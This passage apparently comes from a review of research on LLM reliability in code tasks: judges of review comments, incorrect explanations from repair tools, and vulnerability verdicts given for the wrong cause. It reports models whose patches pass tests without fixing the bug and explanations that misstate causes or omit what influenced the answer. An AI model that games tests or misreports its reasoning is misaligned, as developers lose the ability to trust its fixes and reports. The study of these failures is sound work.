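| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.74% | 96.07% | 12.31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.46% | 97.38% | 9.23% |
| *Calls every comment sound* | *63.8%* | *100%* | *0%* |
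| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.82% | 87.77% | 2.31% |

GLM-5.3 did best among the models without special training, but it caught only 27 of the 130 unsound comments and beat the trivial strategy by less than seven percentage points. Claude Opus 5, the best bug finder in the study by Yang and colleagues, caught 15, and GPT-5.5 caught 12. A model that can find bugs evidently may still fail to notice that someone else's claim about the code is false.

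The scoring was also lenient. Pan and colleagues gave a model credit if it noticed and corrected a comment's error while working, even if it then called the comment sound. Some models may also have corrected errors without mentioning them. For example, a model that sees an unused import next to the comment "These imports are used" might assume the reviewer made a slip and judge what they presumably meant. That would be sensible in conversation but is a poor way to check a claim.

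Pan and colleagues made their own judge, Sentinel, by training Qwen3-Coder-30B on a separate part of the benchmark. During training, a stronger model that had been given the right answer suggested what the judge should look at next, without revealing the answer. In one example, a comment reported an unused import. The judge searched the project, didn't find the import and was about to call the comment false. But it had searched the version from before the pull request, so the stronger model directed it to the proposed change, which added the import. After training, Sentinel flagged 52 of the test comments as unsound, 49 of them correctly, but missed 81 other unsound comments.

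These results are weaker evidence about AI-written comments than the benchmark's purpose suggests. People wrote all the original comments, since the researchers had removed those by known bots, and 370 of the 435 unsound ones are artificial edits. A comment with a swapped function name is not much like an elaborate warning about an infinite loop. Sentinel also trained on the same kinds of edits used in the test, so some of its advantage may come from recognizing them. The share of unsound comments in the test set is also artificially high, at 36%, compared with only about 8% among the human comments that the experts kept.

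Models reject too much correct code and accept too many incorrect comments. These results come from different models and tasks, but they are compatible. A review comment usually alleges a problem, so a model biased toward judging code faulty would make both mistakes. The negated comments fit this explanation less well, because many of them no longer allege a problem. A general tendency to accept whatever text they are given would better explain why models accept these comments.

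### Checking comments against the change

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes a narrower approach, using comments that AI tools really produced. Its judge, developed with the software company Atlassian, reads only a review comment and the diff (the lines a pull request adds or removes). It counts the comment as hallucinated if the diff fails to support any of its claims. This tests whether the comment is grounded in the diff, not whether it is true.

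The test works well when the diff contains the evidence. One AI comment recommended calling `isPresent` on a value, assuming it was a Java Optional, a container that may be empty. But the diff called `length` on the same value, which an Optional doesn't allow, so the recommended code could not have worked. HalluJudge identified this correctly. Another comment warned of database injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query, although the change contained no query and only altered how the program called a service.

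A diff is much less useful for checking a review comment when the evidence lies elsewhere. CodeRabbit's warning about endless page requests referred to visible code, but the server's behavior made it wrong. A comment about a conflict with another file may also be true even though nothing in the diff supports it. More than half of CodeRabbit's false alarms involved the wider system, other files or the development process, so a judge that reads only the diff would have little basis for refuting them.

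To evaluate HalluJudge, researchers labeled 143 AI comments on Atlassian's internal projects and found that 32 (22%) were hallucinated. The best version, which used Gemini 3 and examined arguments for and against each comment, scored 0.85 on precision, recall and F1. These scores are probably averages over hallucinated and sound comments, because other versions have recalls of 0.74 and 0.64, which no whole number of comments out of 32 can produce. If the average weights the two groups by size, a recall of 0.85 means that the best version classified about 85% of all comments correctly, compared with 78% for calling every comment sound.

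Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared HalluJudge's verdicts with the reactions of Atlassian's developers, who had given a thumbs-up to 370 of 557 comments. They report 67% agreement, but this is the average of two percentages. Of the comments that HalluJudge rated sound, 69% had a thumbs-up, and of the comments with a thumbs-up, HalluJudge rated 65% sound. A judge that rated every comment sound would score 66% and 100%, for an average of 83%. The same figures imply that HalluJudge flagged about 35% of the comments that developers liked and about 42% of those they disliked, so its verdicts were only weakly related to their reactions.

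That doesn't show that HalluJudge was wrong, because a developer's preference is a weak test of whether a comment is true. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may give a thumbs-up out of politeness or a thumbs-down as a matter of taste. The second problem can be large, since 42% of the rejections in the CodeRabbit replies concerned comments that were valid but didn't suit the developer's plans or style. A false comment can also earn a thumbs-up if it is convincing enough, and it is then counted as a success.

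## Incorrect explanations of automatic bug fixes

Automated program repair uses software to write patches for known bugs. A repair tool takes the faulty code, often with the failing tests, and produces a changed version. Tools built on language models can also explain what was wrong and why the change fixes it. The explanation still matters even though a developer can run the patch, because a successful test run leaves much about the patch unverified.

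### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Researchers call a patch plausible if the changed program passes all the available tests. A plausible patch can still be incorrect, meaning that it fails to restore the behavior the developers intended, because tests cover only some of that behavior. *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair* (2024) gives an example from Jsoup, a Java library that processes web pages. The failing test happened to contain a "src" tag, and the model wrote a patch that passed this test without handling the general case. The study's repair tool, D4C, produced 210 plausible patches, of which 30 were incorrect.

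For SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11.0% of plausible patches are incorrect. This inflates the repair tools' success rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Running all of the developers' tests would still miss 11 of the 22 incorrect patches that the researchers identified.

The problem is worse when the only test is whether a crash stops. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) examined 31 GPT-4o patches for operating-system code, all of which prevented the crash. It judged 14 wrong because they had little in common with the developers' fix. Another seven changed the right functions but did not properly address the root cause. However, the developers' fix is an imperfect standard because a bug can have more than one good fix. D4C once inserted a single line that had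 the same effect as the developers' changes in two places.

A wrong diagnosis is a common reason automatic bug fixes fail. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) examines repairs of bugs introduced by a change to working code. Of the failed repairs, 44% began with the wrong root cause. In another 24%, the patch was wrong but the tests were too weak to reveal it. An explanation might help in both cases because it states a diagnosis that a developer can check separately from the patch.

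### Two repairs of the same bug

Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, illustrate this with JacksonCore-8, a bug in a Java library for JSON data. It belongs to Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs with the developers' fixes and tests. The faulty function is short:

```java
public char[] getTextBuffer() {
    if (_inputStart >= 0) return _inputBuffer;
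    if (_resultArray != null) return _resultArray;
    if (_resultString != null)
        return _resultArray = _resultString.toCharArray();
    if (!_hasSegments) return _currentSegment;
    return contentsAsArray();
}
```

According to FasterXML's *TextBuffer* documentation, the function returns the buffer's contents as a single array, even if the buffer collected them in several segments. When the text has only one segment, the second-to-last statement returns that segment without checking whether it is null, the value that indicates a missing array. Code that tries to use a null result as an array will crash.

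Two repair tools, ReInFix and ThinkRepair, each produced a patch and an explanation. ReInFix's explanation identified the missing null check, and its patch was correct. According to ThinkRepair's explanation, the mistake was returning the current segment at all. But returning it is right when the text has only one segment, because that segment can hold the entire contents. ThinkRepair's patch was incorrect, even though it passed all the available tests.

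The test results alone give a developer no reason to prefer either patch, but the explanations do. A developer who knows what the function should return can see that ThinkRepair's explanation treats correct behavior as the bug, and can then read the patch to check whether it breaks the one-segment case. This requires some knowledge of the library but no new test.

### How often the explanations were wrong

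Nguyen Tung and colleagues collected 1,756 explanations from three systems, ThinkRepair, ReInFix and MORepair, and found that 1,217 (69.3%) were incorrect.

| System | Underlying model | Explanations | Incorrect | Share incorrect | Share incorrect, Defects4J only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | Code Llama 13B | 431 | 377 | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| MORepair | Code Llama 13B | 614 | 434 | 70.7% | 79.4% |
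| ReInFix | GPT-4o | 711 | 406 | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| All three | | 1,756 | 1,217 | 69.3% | 70.5% |

Meta released Code Llama in 2023 and OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to current models. The systems also explained different sets of bugs. MORepair's lower overall rate comes partly from other benchmarks, where 63.4% of its explanations were incorrect.

Two annotators with three to five years of experience in programming and program repair labeled each explanation independently, with substantial initial agreement (a kappa of 0.78). If they disagreed or one was unsure, a third joined the discussion. Each label took 183 seconds on average, and the whole set took 178 hours. The annotators could work this quickly because they had the bug report, the failing tests and the developers' own fix. A developer reviewing a new patch has no finished fix to compare it with and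 would probably need longer.

The 69.3% figure is also probably higher than what a reviewer would see. The researchers removed incomplete responses and duplicates but did not limit the dataset to patches that passed the tests. A team that runs its tests first would discard many bad patches, and their explanations, before anyone read them.

A single label also doesn't show which part of an explanation was wrong. *Leveraging Mutation Analysis for LLM-based Repair of Quantum Programs* (2026) separately evaluates what each explanation says about the bug's location, cause and fix. An explanation that gives the right line but the wrong cause could still help a developer start looking. In the JacksonCore-8 case, ThinkRepair's explanation pointed to the line that needed the null check.

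### Right patches with wrong reasons, and the reverse

Nguyen Tung and colleagues describe incorrect explanations as a sign of unreliable repairs. To test this, they would need to count how many correct patches came with incorrect explanations and how many incorrect patches came with correct ones. They report neither number, so their evidence is limited to individual cases. The digit-counting bug in Jin and Chen's study is a small counterexample, since the model misdescribed the type of bug but gave the right condition for fixing it.

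The closest available measurement comes from Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*. They gave 832 bugs from Defects4J to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting the models run code. Each model had to write a patch and complete a task that tested its understanding of the bug. In one version, the model identified which existing tests failed because of the bug. In another, it wrote new tests, which counted as valid if they failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix.

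Better understanding was associated with better patches. GPT-5's average F1 score for identifying the failing tests was 0.61 on bugs it plausibly repaired and 0.21 on the others. The other two models showed similar gaps. This doesn't establish that understanding produced the repairs, because an easy bug is easier both to understand and to repair.

The exceptions were common. Depending on the model, 45.7% to 67.7% of the new tests accompanying plausible patches were invalid, and 25.8% to 42.7% of those accompanying failed patches were valid. Some of the invalid tests didn't compile, which is little evidence of whether the model understood the bug. Others left out the condition that triggers the bug. These figures count tests rather than explanations, and some bugs contributed several tests, but they make it doubtful that a reader could infer a patch's quality from the quality of the accompanying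 reasons, or vice versa.

Cai and colleagues also report that a model can write a new test that agrees with its own patch but contradicts the developers' fix. The patch and the test appear to confirm each other, although both rest on the same mistake. An explanation can support a bad patch in the same way, so checking a patch against its explanation can mislead a reviewer. The researchers examined 812 repairs by hand and found 72.7% faulty. Of the faulty repairs, 45.9% changed code that had not caused the bug.

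### How MetaReJ looks for incorrect explanations

Because checking by hand is slow, Nguyen Tung and colleagues built MetaReJ, a program that flags explanations likely to be incorrect. It questions the model that wrote the explanation and looks for contradictions, without needing the developers' fix or a second model. This is a form of metamorphic testing, in which a tester who doesn't know the right output changes the input in a controlled way and checks whether the output changes as it should.

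1. **Rewrite the program.** MetaReJ makes variants of the buggy program. Some keep the same behavior and therefore the same bug, for example by turning a series of "if" statements into nested ones. Others change the behavior, for example by replacing ">=" with ">". It runs the tests and keeps a variant of the first kind only if it fails the same tests as the original, and one of the second kind only if it fails different tests. It then selects five varied examples of each.
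2. **Ask for new explanations.** For each variant, MetaReJ shows the model its original patch and asks how to fix the variant.
3. **Ask whether they apply.** MetaReJ shows the model the original buggy program with each new explanation and asks whether the explanation applies to it. The model should answer "yes" for variants with the same bug and "no" for those with a different bug.
4. **Compute the violation score.** An unexpected answer counts as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and an expected answer as 0.

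The violation score is the average over all the answers:

violation score = (points from same-bug variants + points from different-bug variants) ÷ number of variants

Suppose a model answers "no" for three of the five same-bug variants, "yes" for two of the different-bug variants and "not sure" for another. The score is (3 + 2.5) ÷ 10, or 0.55. MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect because the score is above 0.5. The published illustration of JacksonCore-8 shows one variant of each kind. ThinkRepair gave the unexpected answer both times and scored 1, while ReInFix scored 0.

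The method assumes that a model able to write a correct explanation can also recognize which explanations fit the original bug. This is less certain when a variant keeps the original bug. For example, changing ">=" to ">" in getTextBuffer introduces a new fault but leaves the missing null check in place. A good explanation of that variant might mention both problems. A model could then reasonably answer that the explanation also applies to the original bug, and MetaReJ would count that answer as a contradiction.

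### What the detection scores mean

Averaged over the three systems, 92% of the explanations that MetaReJ flagged were incorrect (its precision), and it caught 64% of the incorrect ones (its recall). Its average Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, was 0.39. The MCC combines all four possible outcomes:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of incorrect explanations the detector flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of correct explanations it does not flag, and FP is the number it does. An MCC of 1 means perfect detection, 0 means no better than chance, and −1 means every decision is wrong.

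For comparison, a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 69.3% on the full dataset.

| System | Precision if everything is flagged | MetaReJ's precision | Incorrect explanations caught | Correct explanations left alone | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair | 87.5% | 96% | 72% | 77% | 0.34 |
| ReInFix | 57.1% | 88% | 50% | 91% | 0.43 |
| MORepair | 70.7% | 91% | 70% | 72% | 0.39 |

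MetaReJ's 96% precision on ThinkRepair's explanations is less than nine percentage points higher than that of DrHall, an older detector designed for general questions. DrHall reached 87% by flagging almost all of the explanations, and its MCC was −0.06. MetaReJ's advantage is clearer for ReInFix, where its precision was 88% and DrHall's was 57%. The 91% for MORepair is inconsistent with the other figures in its row, which imply a precision of about 86%.

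These rates imply that MetaReJ would flag about 870 of the 1,756 explanations, including about 90 correct ones. About half of the 890 or so unflagged explanations would still be incorrect, compared with 69.3% of the full set, so a developer could not assume that an unflagged explanation was sound. The procedure also takes 20 further requests to the model per explanation.

Replacing the first model with Claude Opus 4.5 in the third step lowered the MCC for all three systems. A stronger model may be better at deciding whether an explanation applies, but its answers no longer show whether the first model contradicts itself, which could explain the drop.

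### Consistently wrong models

MetaReJ can't detect a mistake that the model repeats. Nguyen Tung and colleagues found this to be the most common reason it missed incorrect explanations, and illustrate it with Lang-12, a bug in a Java function that generates random strings. The function can receive a list of characters to choose from, but it doesn't check whether the list is null or empty. ThinkRepair instead attributed the bug to a condition that tests whether the start and end values are both zero, and its patch changed the condition to test whether either value is zero.

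MetaReJ then rewrote the function without changing its behavior. The model gave the same wrong explanation for the variant and answered that it applied to the original, which is the expected answer. For another variant, MetaReJ deleted the condition that ThinkRepair had identified as the cause of the bug. The model produced a different explanation and correctly answered that it did not apply. Neither answer was a violation, so MetaReJ did not detect the incorrect explanation.

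The patch and explanation for Lang-12 also agree with each other, so comparing them would not have helped a reviewer either. The explanation may be faithful, if the model's mistaken belief about the condition led to the patch. Finding the error requires evidence from outside the model, such as a test with an empty list of characters.

This weakness could matter more as models improve. MetaReJ missed half of the incorrect explanations from ReInFix, the most accurate of the three systems, compared with less than a third of those from the other two. Three systems are too few to establish a trend, but a more capable model might well be more consistent in its errors too.

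### When developers rate the explanations

*Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (Valenzuela-Toledo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much more favorable result, based on developers' opinions. GitHub Actions automatically builds, tests and deploys software, and produces a log when a run fails. The researchers selected ten failure logs from JavaScript projects and had Llama 3 70B explain them. They invited 811 developers to rate the explanations, and 31 took part.

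| Statement about the explanation | Partly or fully agreed |
|---|---|
| The diagnostic reasoning is sound | 87.1% |
| It contains nothing inappropriate or incorrect | 83.5% |
| It reflects the details and context of the failure | 82.6% |
| It diagnoses the failure accurately | 78.4% |
| It is unlikely to mislead | 78.2% |

The average was about 82%, though the statement closest to naming the right cause scored slightly below 80%. Ratings were higher and more consistent for short logs than for long ones. Participants who used automated building and deployment in their main work gave a median rating of 4.5 out of 5, and the others gave 3.2.

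These results measure perceived correctness. Valenzuela-Toledo and colleagues showed each explanation beside its log, so participants could notice if it misquoted an error message or recommended something that made no sense. Their agreement is evidence that the explanations were understandable and fitted the logs. But the survey did not compare the explanations with the eventual fixes, and participants did not have to try the suggested steps, so a convincing explanation that gave the wrong cause could have received the highest rating. One participant noted that a recommendation helps only if it identifies the root cause correctly.

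The 82% approval rate and the 69.3% rate of incorrect explanations can't be compared to measure how easily developers are fooled, because the tasks and models differed. A log often contains the error message that needs explaining, such as one reporting a missing file or a conflict between two libraries, whereas explaining a repair requires finding a fault in the program's logic. To measure how often developers approve of incorrect explanations, researchers would need to have developers rate a set of explanations and experts then check the same set against the confirmed causes. This still wouldn't show whether the explanations change which patches developers accept, which the experiment with the repair tool AutoSD examined.

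## Correct vulnerability verdicts that name the wrong cause

*Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a C function that Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called vulnerable, but for the wrong reason. The model identified the flaw as a call to sprintf, which writes formatted text into memory without checking whether it fits. The real flaw was a call to strncpy, which stops copying at a limit set by the programmer and which the model classed as safe. In general, strncpy is unsafe if the limit exceeds the available space, and it can leave out the byte that marks the end of the text.

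A developer who trusted this explanation would probably replace sprintf with snprintf, its length-limited version, and leave strncpy alone. The team would then close the alert with the vulnerability still in the code. A benchmark that checks only verdicts would score the model's answer as correct.

### How the study scored the reasons

To measure how often this happens, Lu and colleagues used 114 CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. For each one, they took the code before and after the developers' patch, along with related code such as the functions that call it. Ten models each examined all 228 samples under two prompts, producing 4,560 outputs. The plain prompt asked whether the code was vulnerable and why, and the guided prompt also named a type of weakness to look for. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5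 Pro and Grok 4, and none is newer than mid-2025.

GPT-5 judged each explanation by comparing it with a reference account of the root cause and the fix. The researchers reviewed 200 explanations that it had marked as mismatches and found that it was wrong about 3% of them. GPT-5 had also drafted the reference accounts from bug reports, patches and developers' discussions. Two of the researchers reviewed the drafts that GPT-5 had low confidence in or that contained unresolved conflicts, but a high-confidence mistake could have ended up in both the reference and the judgment.

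The score depends on whether the code is vulnerable, what the model concludes and whether its reason matches the reference. The function from the first section can illustrate each outcome. The vulnerable version uses strcpy to copy a name into a 16-byte buffer, and the patched version rejects names that are too long.

| Version | Verdict | Reason (invented examples) | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
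| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | A long name will overflow the space | True positive |
| Vulnerable | Vulnerable | The function never frees the memory for the name | False negative |
| Vulnerable | Safe | Any | False negative |
| Patched | Safe | Any | True negative |
| Patched | Vulnerable | The function never frees the memory for the name | False positive |
| Patched | Vulnerable | The length check stops the overflow, but the function silently discards long names | True negative |

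The complaint about memory is false, because C releases this kind of array automatically when the function ends. On the vulnerable version, the score therefore treats the complaint as a missed vulnerability, even though the verdict is right. The reasoning F1 score then combines precision and recall in the usual way:

reasoning F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives in the table. The rules are stricter for vulnerable code than for patched code. A model that calls the patched function safe because "strcpy checks the length itself" gets full credit, although that reason is false and would be dangerous if a developer believed it.

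### How many correct verdicts had the wrong cause

Of the 4,560 verdicts, 2,394 were correct, and 725 of those (30.3%) came with a cause that didn't match the reference. Another version of the paper gives the share as 36.4%.

The correct verdicts include patched code that a model rightly called safe, so neither figure is the share of detected vulnerabilities with a wrong explanation. Grok 4, for example, had 128 correct verdicts in a set with only 114 vulnerable samples. Lu and colleagues do not report how many of the 725 mismatches concerned vulnerable code, which could change the result considerably. If all of the mismatches but only half of the correct verdicts concerned vulnerable code, 61% of the detected vulnerabilities would have had a wrong explanation.

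The verdicts were also often wrong. Under the plain prompt, 1,172 of 2,280 (51.4%) were correct, and the guided prompt raised this to only 53.6%. Random guessing would get about 50%, as half the samples were vulnerable and half were patched. Some of the correct verdicts with wrong reasons were therefore probably correct by chance, since a model that often reports imaginary flaws will sometimes report one in a function that has a real flaw.

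Even for Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the F1 score fell from above 60% for verdicts alone to below 50% when the reason also had to be right. Llama 3.1 8B scored below 10% on the stricter measure. Even 60% for verdicts alone is low, because a model that called everything vulnerable would score 67% on these pairs.

A model is less likely to pass by luck when it must judge both a vulnerable and a non-vulnerable version of the same code, because repeating one verdict gets only one of them right. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. The guided prompt, which names a weakness, improved the models' reasoning. A developer searching unfamiliar code doesn't usually know which weakness to name, but one triaging a static analyzer's warning often does, because the warning gives a bug type.

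### An earlier case of a right answer by luck

Ullah, Han and colleagues, in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023), found cases where models, including GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, gave the correct verdict but the wrong reasons. They built SecLLMHolmes, a set of 228 small and real-world code samples with reference explanations, and tested eight models on it.

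One sample prepares text for a web page. It rejects inputs of 32 or more characters and reserves a 129-byte buffer for the result, on the assumption that no character expands to more than four. But it turns each ampersand into the five characters "&amp;", so an input of 31 ampersands needs 155 bytes and overflows the buffer.

Codechat-bison, a version of PaLM 2, correctly classified this code as vulnerable, but its explanation was wrong. It attributed the vulnerability to a missing check on the input's length. The program does check the length, and the mistake is in the assumed expansion. A developer who followed the explanation would find the existing check and might reasonably dismiss the warning.

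Ullah and colleagues asked a model ten times whether code containing an overflow was vulnerable. It answered "vulnerable" nine times and "safe" once. It also wrongly answered "vulnerable" all ten times for the patched version, so its correct verdicts on the original were weak evidence that it had noticed the overflow.

Another version of PaLM 2 made the opposite mistake. It correctly described how an attacker could insert their own command because the program blocked semicolons but not other special characters, but then classified the code as safe. A developer who read only the verdict would have missed the correct warning. Ullah and colleagues call such cases unfaithful reasoning, but their test measures correctness, not faithfulness.

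In the study, the answer and the reasoning agreed in most cases, although some models often gave no reason at all. With one prompt, codechat-bison was right about 24 of 48 samples and explained only 15 of those answers, 14 of them correctly. Its rate of correct reasoning was therefore 93% (14 of 15), even though its verdicts were no better than chance.

### Wrong causes when the model can read the whole project

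A model that sees only one function may name the wrong cause of a vulnerability because the evidence is in another file. Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, tested this with 100 vulnerable Python functions from real projects and their patched versions. Their system, also called DREA, uses two models. A planner proposes a possible vulnerability and requests evidence, and a cheaper explorer searches the project's files and returns what it finds. They repeat this for about ten rounds before the planner gives its verdict.

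A vulnerability in the software package invenio-drafts-resources shows why the other files matter. A function named "publish" checks the user's permission before it publishes a draft, so it looks protected. But it checks only whether the user may publish in general, not whether they may publish that particular draft, and the default policy allows anyone to publish. DREA found that similar functions passed the draft to the permission check and that this one did not. The developers' patch made "publish" pass the draft too.

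Sun and Meng call a correct "vulnerable" verdict with an incorrect explanation a lucky hit. Their rate includes only vulnerable functions, which avoids the mixed denominator in the study by Lu and colleagues:

lucky-hit rate = vulnerable functions flagged for the wrong reason ÷ all vulnerable functions flagged

The table compares DREA with the same models reading only the function. Each row covers 100 vulnerable and 100 patched functions.

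| Model | Access | Vulnerable functions flagged | Right cause | Wrong cause | Lucky-hit rate | Patched functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function only | 39 | 23 | 16 | 41.0% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Whole project | 80 | 36 | 44 | 55.0% | 45 |
| GLM-4.7 | Function only | 54 | 29 | 25 | 46.3% | 43 |
| GLM-4.7 | Whole project | 59 | 32 | 27 | 45.8% | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | Function only | 42 | 31 | 11 | 26.2% | 25 |
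| GPT-5.2 | Whole project | 53 | 36 | 17 | 32.1% | 28 |

Access to the project helped every model identify more vulnerabilities for the right reason. But DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 41 more vulnerable functions and named the right cause in only 13 more. Sun and Meng suggest that the additional vulnerabilities were harder to explain. The model also flagged more patched functions, so it may have become more likely to flag any function.

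Comparing vulnerable functions with patched ones gives a rough test of whether the lucky hits were guesses. With access to the project, GPT-5.2 failed to identify the documented cause in 64 vulnerable functions but still flagged 17 of them, or 27%. It flagged 28% of the patched functions. So when it missed the real flaw, the flaw's presence seems to have made little difference to its verdict. The corresponding figures for GLM-4.7 are 40% and 38%, which also suggests guessing.

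For DeepSeek-V3.2 they are 69% and 45%, so the model may have responded to something in the vulnerable code that it then described incorrectly. The comparison is approximate because the functions whose flaws a model misses are not a random sample, and some alarms on patched code may have been about another real flaw.

The scoring also counted an explanation as wrong if it described a real vulnerability other than the documented one. GPT-4.1 judged the explanations, and two security researchers who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 96% and 94% of them. When the models' reasoning failed, they often gave "insufficient input validation" as the cause, whatever the actual flaw. For the "publish" function, that explanation could lead a developer to add a check on the draft's identifier that would still let any user publish someone else's draft.

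### Rewriting code without changing its behavior

If a model bases its answer on what a program does, a change in coding style should not change the answer. Lu and colleagues tested this with programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small artificial programs with known flaws. They removed comments that gave the flaw away, marked the lines essential to the flaw in 100 samples, and applied 26 kinds of transformation to the other lines. Each new version had to compile, and at least two of three LLMs had to rate its behavior as the same as the original's.

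The table gives the reasoning F1 scores for five of the ten models and the average for all ten.

| Model | Plain prompt, original | Plain prompt, rewritten | Guided prompt, original | Guided prompt, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% | 72.1% | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 57.8% | 86.7% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4 | 69.2% | 23.6% | 92.8% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 22.9% | 96.0% | 80.0% |
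| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 24.1% | 51.5% | 57.8% |
| Average of all ten | 53.5% | 26.8% | 62.0% | 47.5% |

With the plain prompt, the average score fell by 26.7 percentage points, half its original value. With the guided prompt, it fell by only 14.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4's score rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost two thirds of its score with the plain prompt but only a sixth when the prompt named the weakness. This may be because the model could still analyze the flaw but was less able to pick it out from the surrounding code.

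The result is evidence that features unrelated to the flaw influenced the models' answers. An explanation that mentions only a missing check omits that influence, just as the rationales in the hint test omitted the hint. But the models may also have seen the public Juliet programs during training, in which case part of the drop comes from the models no longer recognizing them. LLMs agreeing that two programs behave alike doesn't prove that they do, and a faulty rewrite would lower the score unfairly. The recall figures imply that each set has only about 50 vulnerable programs, so each program changes recall by about two percentage points.

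Ullah and colleagues made some deliberately misleading changes, such as naming a safe function "vulnerable" or adding a call to strcpy that could not overflow. Even advanced models of the time gave wrong answers in 26% of cases when function or variable names were changed and in 17% when library functions were added. These models seem to have treated a suspicious name as evidence of a flaw. The sprintf explanation looks similar, since programmers widely regard sprintf as unsafe and strncpy as the more careful choice.

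### What goes wrong in the reasoning

Lu and colleagues read a sample of the incorrect explanations by hand and identified twelve kinds of failure, which they put into four groups.

| Part of the analysis | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| Finding the relevant code | Concentrating on code that has nothing to do with the flaw |
| Understanding the code | Losing track of how data moves; misjudging which code can run; misreading the logic inside a function; misreading how functions or outside systems interact |
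| Drawing a conclusion | Ignoring evidence against the conclusion; mistaking a superficial feature for the cause; assuming something false about the program's surroundings; contradicting an earlier statement |
| Writing the explanation | Inventing code that does not exist; building a far-fetched attack from weak clues; repeating generalities |

GPT-5 then sorted the incorrect explanations from the main experiment into these categories, giving each one up to four labels. For all ten models, most failures involved misunderstanding the code or drawing a bad conclusion from it. Fewer involved inventing something, such as a variable or function that does not exist.

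These explanations are still fabricated rationales, because the cause they give does not exist. But the code they cite usually does exist, which makes them harder to catch. A quick search can expose an invented function, but a search for sprintf or strncpy would succeed, and the reviewer would then have to work out what each call does in that program. In the ampersand example, a reviewer could easily believe that the code never checks the input's length until they read the line that does.

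One mistake often led to another, so correcting only the last sentence of a model's explanation could leave the original mistake in place. For example, a model that misidentified which branch of a program could run might then overlook the safety check in that branch and conclude that the program had none. When a model failed to work out what the code did, it often relied on familiar patterns.

### Making the model connect its reasons

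To reduce these errors, Lu and colleagues developed DAGVUL, which trains a model to write its analysis as a directed acyclic graph. Arrows in the graph show which statements depend on others, and they never form a loop, so a conclusion cannot support itself.

Their example is a program that copies user input into a 100-byte space with strcpy. Before copying, it calls a function named "is_safe", which looks only for the characters "../" that attackers use to reach other folders. The analysis has three parts:

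1. **Record facts from the code.** The space holds 100 bytes, the input comes from a user, and the program copies it with strcpy if "is_safe" finds no "../".
2. **Draw inferences from those facts.** The space can hold at most 99 characters and the end marker. "is_safe" does not check the length, so a long input can reach the copy.
3. **Reach a conclusion for each route.** An input of 100 or more characters without "../" overflows the space. An input that contains "../" never reaches strcpy, so that route is safe.

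Each inference must cite the earlier statements it uses and name the kind of analysis, such as following data through the program. The model may add a statement only after writing everything that statement depends on. A graph is "closed" if every route from a recorded fact ends in a conclusion, with no statement left unused.

The researchers first trained two models of about 8 billion parameters on 8,157 example graphs. DeepSeek-R1 had written the underlying analyses with the reference answers available, and a filter removed those that copied the answers too closely. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for good outputs:

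reward = w₁ × closed + w₂ × correct conclusion

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each part counts. A program checked whether the graph was closed, and DeepSeek-R1 judged whether the graph's conclusion matched the reference.

Lu and colleagues report that DAGVUL improved the reasoning F1 score by an average of 18.9% over the alternatives. The test used 114 functions that the models had not seen in training, half of them vulnerable. For Qwen3-8B with the plain prompt, the published scores imply the following counts.

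| Method | Vulnerable functions with the right cause, of 57 | False alarms on patched code | Reasoning F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 31 | 27 | 53.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 44 | 33 | 65.7% |
| Graph format without training | 32 | 17 | 60.4% |
| Graph format, trained on examples | 32 | 12 | 63.4% |
| DAGVUL | 33 | 3 | 71.0% |

Nearly all of DAGVUL's advantage comes from fewer false alarms. It identified the right cause in only two more cases than the direct question did, and in 11 fewer than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A team with too many warnings to inspect might accept that trade, because 33 of DAGVUL's 36 reports would be worth reading, but a team trying to find every vulnerability might not. The graph format also helped little without the reinforcement learning, since an untrained model did better with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

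With the guided prompt, Qwen3-8B reached 75.5% after DAGVUL training, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 76.1% in its best setting. With only 114 functions, this difference is too small to rank the two models.

DAGVUL raised the share of closed graphs from 32.9% to 73.3% for Qwen3-8B, but a closed graph can still be wrong. A model might record that strncpy limits a copy, infer that the copy fits and conclude that the route is safe, without comparing the limit with the available space. Every statement would be cited and the graph would be closed. The reward checks the structure and the conclusion, but not whether each intermediate statement is true. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to audit the individual steps.

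## Checking each step of a model's memory-safety reasoning

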